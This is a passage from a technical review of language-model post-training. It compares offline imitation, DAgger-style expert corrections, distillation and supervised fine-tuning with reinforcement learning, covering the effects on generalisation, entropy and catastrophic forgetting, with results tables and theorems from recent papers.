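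The last term, D_labels, measures how much the noisy expert's labels differ from those of an equally noisy copy of the learner in the states the learner visits. The constant κ is an upper limit on how much more often the noise produces an action than the policies do, among the actions the policies use. It equals 1 for deterministic policies. With η = 0.01, T = 1,000 and κ = 1, the first fraction is about 24,000 in the offline bound and 1.03 in the online one.

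They also prove that offline imitation cannot avoid the exponential growth in the worst case, even if the learner knows η and ν. The theorem assumes the learner has no reward signal, so it does not cover the common practice of discarding expert solutions with wrong final answers. Their online algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of runs that grows at most as T² for any kind of noise.

The three analyses reach different conclusions because they assume different things about the errors:

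| Assumption | Offline imitation | Expert labels in the learner's states |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate per step is fixed at ε, however long the task | Cost up to T²ε | Cost up to uTε |
| Expert is clean, the model can represent it, and one set of parameters serves every step | No dependence on T if total reward is bounded | No better in the worst case |
| Expert's data are noisy, but the clean expert is the standard | Data needed can grow exponentially with T | Data needed grow at most polynomially with T |

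The experiments support NAIL more than they support online training in general. In one, small transformers learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate results. SFT learned fastest when the expert's tokens were uncorrupted. Sriraman and colleagues then corrupted each of the expert's tokens with probability 0.2 and randomised everything after the first corrupted token. A practical version of NAIL still reached perfect accuracy, but SFT and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million expert interactions.

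NAIL differs from standard on-policy distillation mainly in that its learner always writes its most probable token. Standard distillation samples tokens at random, so it more often reaches states where the expert's labels are useless. In a second test, on school mathematics, the teacher was a 1-billion-parameter model that answered 59.9% of problems correctly at ordinary sampling randomness and none at a very high setting. Every online method beat SFT when the teacher used the ordinary setting, but only one variant of NAIL learned anything when it used the very high one.

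Training on the states the learner visits can also mislead it. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, describe a two-step task with a good and a bad candidate policy. The bad policy often visits a state that the good one would rarely reach but would handle poorly. If training starts with the bad policy, a DAgger-style objective compares both candidates on the bad policy's runs, so training never switches to the good one. Their correction multiplies the loss in each state by an importance weight, which is the candidate's probability of reaching that state divided by the current policy's, capped at 1.

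Liu and colleagues also prove that learning from the teacher's own runs can match the best rate achievable online, even when the student can't represent the teacher. They measure success by KL(student‖teacher) and assume limits on how much any candidate differs from the teacher. This does not contradict the noisy-expert theorem, because the student is judged by how closely it matches the teacher, including any mistakes the teacher makes.

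### Letting the student start

Software engineering is a natural test of these ideas because an agent may take 80 turns to find and fix a bug, and opening the wrong file early can affect everything that follows. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) first measured the shift between students and expert in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*. They ran students and an expert 50 times each on ten problems, converted each run's history into a vector at every turn, and compared the resulting distributions. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising, even though the students had already trained on the expert's runs.

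In their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, the student begins a task and the expert takes over at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert receives the history without being told that another model produced it. The researchers kept only runs whose final code passed all the tests, and discarded any that repeated the same action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row. They trained the student on the expert's turns alone.

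The larger student was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also its expert. The table gives the share of problems the student solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training data | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
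| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrections, but also training on the student's turns | 31.8% |
| Corrections, without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

A student trained on the even mixture solved 23 more problems than one trained on 2,000 full expert runs, with slightly less data. A 7-billion-parameter student whose expert was a 32-billion-parameter open model improved by 14% relative to ordinary imitation. In early tests, mixing corrections with full expert runs worked better than either alone, so the student still benefited from seeing how the expert starts a task. Later handovers seemed to help slightly more, at 32.6% for turns 16 to 30 against 31.0% for turns 0 to 6, but the difference was only eight problems.

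The student's own turns were the most in-distribution text in the dataset, yet training on them cancelled nearly all the gain at 32 billion parameters. Training only on the student's own successful runs made the larger model much worse and did little for the smaller one. The useful data combined situations the student had created with actions the expert chose. Any advice to stay close to the model's distribution therefore needs to be separate for the states in the data and the actions taken in them.

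*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) followed the original algorithm more closely. Student and teacher took turns at random within each run. The teacher acted less often as training went on, but it labelled every state. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of SWE-bench Verified. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points higher than those from on-policy distillation, the strongest alternative the paper trained.

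A variant in which the student started and the teacher finished also beat SFT and GRPO, but only roughly matched on-policy distillation. Li, Qiang and colleagues argue that a weak student often fails early, so the teacher takes over unpromising runs. The teacher's turns keep enough runs on course to produce useful states.

### Where a wrong token matters

Leaving the expert's path is not always harmful. Writing "great" where an expert wrote "excellent" rarely affects the rest of an answer, whereas changing a plus to a minus can make a calculation wrong. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) use "Bridges" for places where the next token must be exact and "Gardens" for places where many tokens are acceptable.

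They define exposure bias as the student's average error on its own unfinished answers minus its average error on the teacher's, where the error is KL(teacher‖student) for the next token. To find where this bias comes from, they consider forcing the teacher to write token a in state s and letting it continue normally everywhere else. The resulting increase in the student's error, per visit to s, is the sensitivity κ(a|s), which is unrelated to the κ in the noisy-expert bound. Under some regularity conditions,

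$$\text{exposure bias} \le \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_*}\Big[\sum_a \kappa(a \mid s)\,|\Delta(a \mid s)| + c\,\lVert\Delta(\cdot \mid s)\rVert_1^2\Big]$$

where Δ is the student's probability minus the teacher's, c is a constant, and d with the star now refers to the teacher's states. A Bridge is a state whose sensitivities add up to more than a chosen threshold. If the student gives a token 2 percentage points too much probability, the first term rises by 0.1 when κ is 5 but by only 0.002 when κ is 0.1. Training on the teacher's text is therefore riskiest where a small remaining error can send the student into states that it handles badly.

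This could explain why adding hard labels (single tokens sampled from the teacher's distribution) to soft labels (the teacher's full next-token probabilities) improved a student's benchmark scores, even though soft labels contain more information. The mixture made the student worse at imitating the teacher on the teacher's own text, but it also lowered exposure bias, which more than made up for the poorer fit. Wang and colleagues argue that hard labels concentrate probability on safe tokens at Bridges, and soft labels preserve variety in Gardens. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible student, both kinds of label would lead to the same result, so the benefit must come from limited data or capacity.

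A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student distilled from a 7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 51.9% on four reasoning benchmarks with soft labels, 52.5% with hard labels and 53.6% with a fixed mixture. A version with an added penalty meant to discourage risky tokens reached 55.2%. The fixed mixture also scored slightly higher than on-policy distillation while using about a tenth of the training resources, so some exposure bias can be reduced without sampling from the student. Applying the mixture to the student's own unfinished answers also improved on-policy distillation, which suggests that the two remedies are partly complementary.

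Wang and colleagues could calculate κ exactly only in small artificial tasks, where it was highest at the tokens that decided the outcome. For real models they used stand-ins such as the teacher's confidence, giving hard labels more weight when the teacher was confident. Reversing that rule lowered performance, as their account predicts, but a teacher can also be confident where a mistake would do little harm.

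## What supervised training on expert solutions does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written solutions can make a capable model worse at mathematics, but SFT on a stronger model's long reasoning traces is a standard way to make a model good at it. Experiments seem to disagree largely because they differ in the amount of data, the style of the solutions and what the model could already do.

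### Human solutions to problems the model fails

Qu and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model already good at long mathematical reasoning, failed in all 128 attempts. They compared reinforcement learning on these problems with two kinds of SFT. The first trained the model on complete human solutions. The second trained it on answers that began with the opening of the human solution and continued with the model's own correct completion. The table gives accuracy on the same hard problems and on two mathematics competitions.

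| Accuracy (%) | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 | 29.1 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 | 31.0 | 63.8 |
| SFT, full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 64.1 | 24.5 | 48.1 |
| SFT, human opening and own completion | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 77.6 | 30.1 | 50.9 |

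Qu and colleagues found that SFT on full solutions did 85% worse than reinforcement learning on the hard problems and 32% worse on AIME 2025. Compared with the original model, SFT did slightly better on the hard problems but lost 14 percentage points on AIME, so it damaged a skill the model already had.

It is unclear whether the SFT scores include later reinforcement learning. Qu and colleagues introduce both methods as SFT followed by standard reinforcement learning, but they also describe reinforcement learning after SFT as a further experiment. In that experiment, the model solved virtually no more hard problems than with standard reinforcement learning. If the scores come from SFT alone, the gap on the hard problems partly reflects the other model's long reinforcement learning run on them. Either way, the AIME score fell below its level before training, which is evidence of harm.

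The SFT run was probably very short. The model trained on human solutions to the hard problems and would have scored close to 100% on them if it had memorised those solutions, but it scored 2.0%. Qu and colleagues used three passes through the data with a batch size of 128, which is six updates if the dataset had one solution for each of the 256 hard problems.

In the second kind of SFT, the model had written most of each training answer, but its pass@1 on AIME fell by 10 points, while pass@16 held steady. This fits Zhong and colleagues' finding that text a model writes after an expert's opening can be improbable under its ordinary policy. Qu and colleagues also tried LUFFY, which adds the expert's solution to the model's own rollouts during reinforcement learning, but they could not get it to train stably on human solutions.

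### Too little entropy or too much

Qu and colleagues describe two ways SFT on human solutions can fail to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. After many passes, the model has memorised the solutions, and its entropy is too low for it to explore. If training stops early to avoid this, entropy is too high, and the model can't reliably write in either its own style or the expert's. Entropy also rose and then fell in the three-answer example.

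On long answers, a model that has only partly learned the expert's style can do worse than one that has kept its own style or fully learned the expert's. It may give similar probabilities to the expert's next token and its own usual token, and so switch between styles within one answer. Each switch can lead it into a context that neither the expert's solutions nor its own would contain.

Low entropy hurts reinforcement learning because repeated attempts at a problem become nearly identical. Suppose one model solves each of 100 problems 2% of the time, while another always solves ten and never the other 90. The second model has a higher pass@1 (10% against 2%) but a much lower pass@64 (10% against 73%). With eight rollouts per problem, about 15% of the first model's groups include a correct answer. The second model's groups are all correct or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and learning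 stops.

Setlur and colleagues ran SFT on one rare correct answer to each of 1,000 very hard problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. SFT raised the pass@1 the model reached, but pass@64 fell after about 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. Entropy dropped sharply after SFT and later went as low as 0.01. For comparison, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 has an entropy of about 0.008 nats.

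The model being trained had produced these answers itself, so an unfamiliar style can't explain the loss of entropy. A small set of improbable answers seems to be enough to cause it. Setlur and colleagues expect that a much larger set would ease the problem but take more resources up front. Although the SFT stage narrowed what the model could explore, SFT followed by reinforcement learning outperformed reinforcement learning alone and was the strongest of the existing methods they tested.

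Training on expert solutions might also make a model hallucinate more, that is, confidently state things that are not true. If a solution relies on a fact the model doesn't know, SFT still trains the model to state it, and the model may learn to assert things it doesn't know. Setlur and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, whose title presents this concern as a finding. The experiments with human solutions and rare successes measured only correct final answers, so they provide no direct evidence about hallucination.

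### Fresh and fixed answers from the same model

*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the SFT loss and varied how often the model generated new training answers. The aim was to shorten a reasoning model's answers without losing accuracy. The method samples eight answers to each question, keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and applies the SFT loss to them. This update is also a policy gradient, with a reward of 1 for a kept answer, 0 for any other and no baseline.

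In the fixed version, the model generated and filtered answers to 50 updates' worth of questions at once, trained on them for one pass, and then generated the next set. It did this seven times. On MATH-500, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on fresh answers quickly gave shorter answers and stayed as accurate, while the same model trained on fixed answers shortened them only modestly and became substantially less accurate.

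The amount of harm is surprising, because the answers were at most about 50 updates old. A model that fitted the fixed set perfectly would behave like the earlier model restricted to correct, short answers, and would be more accurate than before. The loss of accuracy therefore probably comes from imperfect fitting. Unlike a fixed set, fresh samples reflect how each update has changed the model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are the main reason their method works. However, the comparison covers one model and one benchmark, and the task was to make existing reasoning more concise, not to learn to solve new problems.

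Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, also caused failures in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Samples at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 made answers too short and lowered accuracy, in some cases to the point of collapse. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss kept rising. The model had written all of these answers with its current parameters, but only a temperature of 1.0 samples from the distribution that the loss adjusts. Even with fresh samples at that temperature, training collapsed after about 250 steps when the researchers divided each answer's loss by the answer's own length.

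The comparison with other SFT methods suggests that unnatural text is harmful even when it comes from the model's own reasoning. The table gives average accuracy for two models on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training answers | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 59.0% | 73.3% |
| Own complete, concise answers (CRST) | 55.6% | 71.6% |
| Own answers with most steps replaced by a marker (StepEntropy) | 40.8% | 46.0% |
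| Own answers with less important tokens deleted (TokenSkip) | 28.7% | 55.6% |
| Own fresh answers, filtered for correctness and length | 59.9% | 72.8% |

TokenSkip also nearly doubled the length of the smaller model's answers, although it was meant to shorten them. Deleting text both removes reasoning and makes the remaining text improbable, so the two effects are hard to separate. Zhao, Chen and colleagues conclude that the training text must be coherent.

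### Distillation from stronger models

Distillation, which trains a model on answers from a stronger one, shows that learning from fixed answers written by another model can work very well. The AI company DeepSeek made both models in the table this way, by fine-tuning small Qwen models on reasoning traces from its much larger model R1. Before any further training, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 93.0% on MATH-500 and 54.0% on AIME 2024. Setlur and colleagues also used distillation before starting their experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a public set of long reasoning traces because it was not a reasoning model.

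Distillation does not always need much data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier successes with small, carefully chosen datasets: s1, with 1,000 examples, and LIMO, with 817. Since Setlur and colleagues also had 1,000 answers, dataset size can't be the only reason some SFT runs fail. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, notes that distillation can give relatively small models better reasoning than reinforcement learning.

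The style of the answers is a more likely reason. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that human solutions are often concise or unlike the model's own reasoning, so SFT on them can produce superficial imitation or memorisation. It predicts that the problem will be worse for small models, and reports that a 2-billion-parameter model struggled to learn under a prescribed reasoning format.

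A long reasoning trace includes the failed attempts, checks and corrections that a finished human proof usually leaves out, so each step is easier to predict from the text before it. It can also show how to recover from a mistake, which would reduce covariate shift. Neither s1 nor LIMO isolates this effect, but it would explain why a model can learn from about a thousand traces written by another model yet struggle with human solutions.

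### Whether supervised fine-tuning generalises

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case against SFT and describes the card-game experiment that Lambert recounts. An 11-billion-parameter model had to combine the numbers on four cards into an equation that equals 24, and the face cards had different values in the test than in training. In a second task, the model followed directions through city streets, answering with compass points in training and with words such as "left" and "right" in the test. Other tests changed the city or the colour of the cards. SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same checkpoint and used the same amount of computation.

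| Score under the changed conditions (%) | Before | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new card values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game in images, new card values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text, new direction words (per step) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation in images, new direction words (per step) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card game in images, new card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
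| Navigation in images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

A model could score 1.3% and still be able to work out the right direction, if it keeps answering "north" when the only valid answers are words like "left". The prompt stated which answers were valid, but this rule never changed during training, so a model could ignore the statement without increasing its SFT loss.

The model trained with reinforcement learning also saw only a single rule and still generalised, but it had extra help from a checker, which told it what was wrong after each attempt before it tried again. Performance on the new card values improved by 6.0 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round. A good part of reinforcement learning's advantage in the card game therefore seems to depend on repeated feedback.

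Chu and colleagues also found that every reinforcement learning run failed without SFT first, because the base model wrote long, unstructured answers from which the checker could not extract a result. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance on the new rules, because the model kept applying the old one.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports a more favourable result for SFT on a similar task. Training on long reasoning traces for the number puzzle Countdown improved models in other subjects, so a narrow task does not by itself prevent SFT from generalising. Performance in those subjects often dipped before it recovered, so testing after a short run can make SFT look worse than it is. This may apply to Qu and colleagues' run if it lasted only a few updates. Poor-quality data also hurt generalisation.

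Hou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve in other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 42.7% to 50.9% in mathematics and from 33.8% to 43.8% elsewhere. For SFT, they first used one correct answer to each of about 15,000 questions, taken either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning. Both sets gave about the same accuracy in mathematics as reinforcement learning, but lower averages elsewhere. The answers from the tuned Qwen2.5-7B generalised better than the stronger model's, and a mixture with 30% of the stronger model's answers did best.

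Part of the gap outside mathematics may come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, the untuned model scored 9.2%, the one trained by reinforcement learning 45.7%, and the one given SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 1.1% is well below what guessing would give, and the SFT model was probably writing answers that the grading software could not read. This benchmark alone accounts for 3.7 points of the gap between the two trained models' twelve-benchmark averages.

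Hou and colleagues then changed the amount of data to match what reinforcement learning had used:

| SFT dataset | Approximate size | Performance outside mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer per question | 15,000 | Below reinforcement learning |
| One correct answer per question solved during reinforcement learning | 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 |
| As many correct answers as in reinforcement learning | 39,000 | Slightly below reinforcement learning |
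| As many answers as in reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 138,000 | About equal to reinforcement learning |

The set of 10,000 did better than the set of 15,000. Hou and colleagues suggest that training on questions the model never solved during reinforcement learning can hurt generalisation. Reinforcement learning leaves such questions out automatically, because when every answer in a group is wrong, all their advantages are zero. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* proposes filtering SFT data to narrow the gap between the two methods.

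About 70% of the answers in the largest set were wrong, yet adding them helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that solutions with wrong answers still contain useful intermediate steps. They also had another model label the method used in each solution. Larger datasets included more rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and solved more questions with them. This is consistent with their explanation that rare methods help SFT generalise, but larger datasets also differ in other ways.

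They support that explanation with a theorem about a one-layer transformer answering questions that each have K correct methods. The SFT data favour one method, but the test requires a particular method that may be rare in those data. SFT generalises if each method needed in the test makes up at least 1/log K of the training answers, but is right at most half the time if each makes up no more than 1/K. For K = 1,000, these thresholds are about 14% and 0.1%. Reinforcement learning generalises in every case, but the theorem assumes that it follows the exact gradient of expected reward and starts from a model that treats all methods alike. The theorem therefore leaves out the main difficulty on hard problems, which is that the model almost never samples a correct answer.

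At the largest scale, Qwen2.5-7B did better outside mathematics with SFT than with reinforcement learning when 90% of the answers came from its own tuned version and 10% from Qwen3-14B. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, an even mixture scored 42.6%, effectively tied with reinforcement learning at 42.5%. Answers from the model's own tuned version alone gave 42.1%, and those from Qwen3-14B alone gave 39.7%. More data did not remove the advantage of answers close to the learner's own. However, producing the tuned version had already required reinforcement learning on the same model.

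The learner's starting ability also matters, but its effect depends on the type of solution. With long reasoning traces, *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that stronger models learned procedures that worked in other subjects, while weaker ones mainly copied the traces' wordiness. With ordinary worked solutions, a strong learner is more likely to get worse. SFT raised the average accuracy of all five of Wu and colleagues' models, which started out weak. It lowered accuracy when Fu and colleagues applied it after reinforcement learning, and Qu and colleagues' model also got worse on AIME. Strong learners can still improve, as Lauffer and colleagues' larger student did when it trained on more expert runs. It had already trained on such runs and knew their format.

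## Loss of earlier abilities

Training a model on one task can weaken abilities that the task does not use, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. SFT on another model's answers often causes a lot of forgetting, while reinforcement learning usually causes much less, even when it reaches similar accuracy on the new task. Two studies from 2025 attribute the difference to on-policy sampling. Later work found that reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting, which may not be visible in an average over many benchmarks.

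### Gains on one task and losses on others

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They also trained OpenVLA-7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. Stronger models wrote the SFT answers for mathematics and chemistry. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

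A model that learns little of the new task usually forgets little too, so comparing a single pair of runs can be misleading. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a substantial loss. The trade-off persisted in larger models, appearing with SFT on chemistry at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

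In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen models on IFEval (following precise instructions), MMLU (general knowledge) or Countdown (arithmetic puzzles). The SFT data were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two tasks, on a mathematics benchmark and on two safety benchmarks. The table gives the gain on the trained task and then the average drop on the other five benchmarks, in percentage points. A negative drop means the average score rose.

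| Gain / drop | IFEval | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

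When Llama was trained on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points and lost 38.5 on other tasks, while GRPO gained 14.6 and lost nothing on average. SFT learned more than GRPO in three of the six comparisons, including both on IFEval, but forgot more in all six.

Some of this loss may only be a change in how the model answers. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary conversation, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 was 41.6% before training. It stayed between 41.2% and 43.1% after reinforcement learning on the three tasks, but fell to between 0.0% and 23.5% after SFT. A win rate of zero suggests that the model had stopped answering in a conversational form. Chen and colleagues cite earlier findings that a suitable prompt or a little retraining can restore lost abilities. Training can also change the model's internal representations. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs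 before and after training, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. Similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, for models equally good at the new task.

### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues found they could predict forgetting from KL(original‖trained), measured on prompts from the new task. This is convenient because nobody can list every ability a model might lose, let alone test them all.

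They established the relationship using a network small enough to train hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. For the digit task, it could output any digit of the right parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained it further on parity alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

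Many policies can do this task perfectly, and their output distributions can be very different. Suppose the original network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2. A network that keeps this distribution has a KL(original‖trained) of 0. If SFT labels instead teach the network to write "0" for every even digit, with a probability of 0.96 on "0" and 0.01 on each of the others, the KL is 2.08 nats and the network is no more accurate.

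Across reinforcement learning and two SFT labellings, a single curve relating forgetting to KL(original‖trained) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL(trained‖original) explained 93%, while measures of change in the network's weights or internal activations explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL(original‖trained) explained 71%.

If distance causes forgetting, SFT should cause very little when it fits the distribution closest to the original network's that gives only correct answers. In the parity task, this is the original network's distribution restricted to correct labels and rescaled. SFT on labels sampled from it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on data generated by a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting. The amount of forgetting therefore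 depends on the distribution that SFT fits, and the SFT loss is not harmful in itself. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a large shift on the new task disrupts unrelated abilities.

### Fresh samples or negative examples

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in sampling from the current model and also in pushing wrong answers down. To separate the two, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on the chemistry questions with four methods:

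| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | REINFORCE with reward 1 or 0 | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from other models | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, was used here without a baseline, so it amounts to SFT on correct answers that the current model has just written. REINFORCE behaved like GRPO, while SimPO was closer to SFT. The two on-policy methods, REINFORCE and GRPO, reached the same accuracy as the other two with less forgetting and a smaller KL divergence, whether or not they used wrong answers.

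A theorem offers a reason. If rewards are 0 or 1, then under certain conditions policy gradient training converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where π₀ is the original policy, Π is the set of policies the model can represent, and P* is the set of policies that are always right. The proof treats each update as two projections. Discarding the wrong answers from the current policy's samples gives the always-right distribution closest to that policy, and the model then fits this distribution.

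In the earlier three-answer example, the policy gives a wrong answer A with probability 0.9 and two right answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.099 and 0.001. The nearest policy that is always right gives B 99% of the time and C 1%, and its KL divergence from the original is log 10, or 2.30 nats. A policy trained with SFT to write only C has a divergence of log 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many answers, that the representable policies form an exponential family, and that one of these policies is always right. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form such a family. The theorem also requires the model to fit the filtered distribution completely at each update, or with errors whose sum stays finite. Ordinary training takes one small step instead, which changes the outcome. The exact reward gradient is about a hundred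 times as large for B's logit as for C's. By the time A's probability has fallen to 1%, the ratio of B to C has grown from 99:1 to roughly 3,000:1, whereas the nearest policy would keep it at 99:1. The extra KL is tiny in this example, because even a policy that gives only B is at 2.31 nats. The theorem also minimises KL(trained‖original), while the best predictor of forgetting is KL(original‖trained).

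### The explanation from reward variance

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the same effect to the advantage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for images and text on seven tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from each task's best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. The score on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, fell from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and rose to 48.3% with GRPO. However, the learning rate for SFT was ten times as high, which could account for part of the difference.

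They define the forgetting risk of an update g as R(g) = gᵀFg, where F is the Fisher information matrix of the earlier tasks. The risk is large when the update changes parameters that those tasks depend on. For one update, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[R(g_{\text{RL}})] = \mathrm{Var}[r]\; R(g_{\text{SFT}}) + \text{error}$$

If a model is right with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. This variance appears in the formula because each sampled answer's gradient is multiplied by its advantage, and the average squared advantage is the variance of the reward. The formula's error term is small only when the policy is already reasonably accurate, so the formula is least reliable for expert answers that the model would hardly ever give.

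Both of the other studies dispute this account, and their REINFORCE runs are the best evidence against it. Without a baseline, the average squared multiplier is p instead of p(1 − p). For a model that is right 80% of the time, that is 0.80 instead of 0.16, so by this reasoning REINFORCE should carry five times the risk. Chen and colleagues found that REINFORCE caused more forgetting than GRPO on IFEval and about as little on MMLU and Countdown. Their optimiser, AdamW, also divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shrinking every gradient by the same factor hardly changes the step.

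The studies agree that an explicit KL penalty is not the main reason. Shenfeld and colleagues did not use one. Chen and colleagues found much the same trade-off with and without it, except when Llama models trained on IFEval. Lai and colleagues found that removing it lowered average accuracy by only half a point, although training became unstable and they had to restart it several times.

### Policies with one mode and with two

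The low forgetting of reinforcement learning is also surprising because one might expect its objective to make a policy lose old abilities faster than SFT's does. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(policy‖target), which researchers call mode-seeking because the policy can settle on one mode, or peak, of the target distribution and ignore the others. SFT minimises KL(expert‖policy), which they call mode-covering because it pushes the policy to cover every peak of the expert's distribution.

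Chen and colleagues examined this with one-dimensional bell curves. The target has an old mode around −3, with 75% of the probability, and a new mode around 3.5, with 25%. They trained each policy until its overlap with the new mode had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, then measured how much overlap with the old mode it had lost.

A policy with a single curve, starting at −3.2, has to leave the old mode to reach the new one. The SFT objective stretches the curve across both modes, and overlap with the old mode falls by 0.64. The mode-seeking objective moves the curve over more completely, and the overlap falls by 0.70. SFT forgets slightly less here, which matches the usual expectation.

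The result reverses for a policy with two curves, one near the old mode and a smaller one at 0.5. The SFT samples all come from the new mode, and the smaller curve fits them far better than the larger one does. Each sample therefore moves the smaller curve to the right and increases its share of the total probability, which takes probability away from the old mode. With a learning rate of 0.15, overlap with the old mode fell by 0.12. At 0.01, SFT did not harm the old mode, but the policy failed to learn the new one. With the mode-seeking objective, the policy learned the new mode at 0.01 and kept the old one almost intact. Samples from the larger curve already fit the target, so they barely change that curve, while samples from the smaller curve move the smaller curve towards 3.5.

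A language model that already does many things is more like the two-curve policy. But when Chen and colleagues moved the new target further from the smaller curve, even the mode-seeking objective began to lose the old mode. The match between reinforcement learning and KL(policy‖target) also depends on a KL penalty, which their language models mostly did not need. They present the simulation as an intuition and leave the theory to later work.

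### Answers from the original model

Training a model on its own answers does not prevent forgetting if they are all generated before training starts. In a method they call Self-SFT, Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the original model, kept the correct ones and trained the model on them for two passes. The table gives the average drop in percentage points and, in brackets, KL(original‖trained) in nats.

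| Drop (KL) | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 6.9 (52.4) | 26.2 (61.1) | 1.6 (2.6) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 34.6 (39.3) | 28.9 (48.4) | 0.3 (4.1) |
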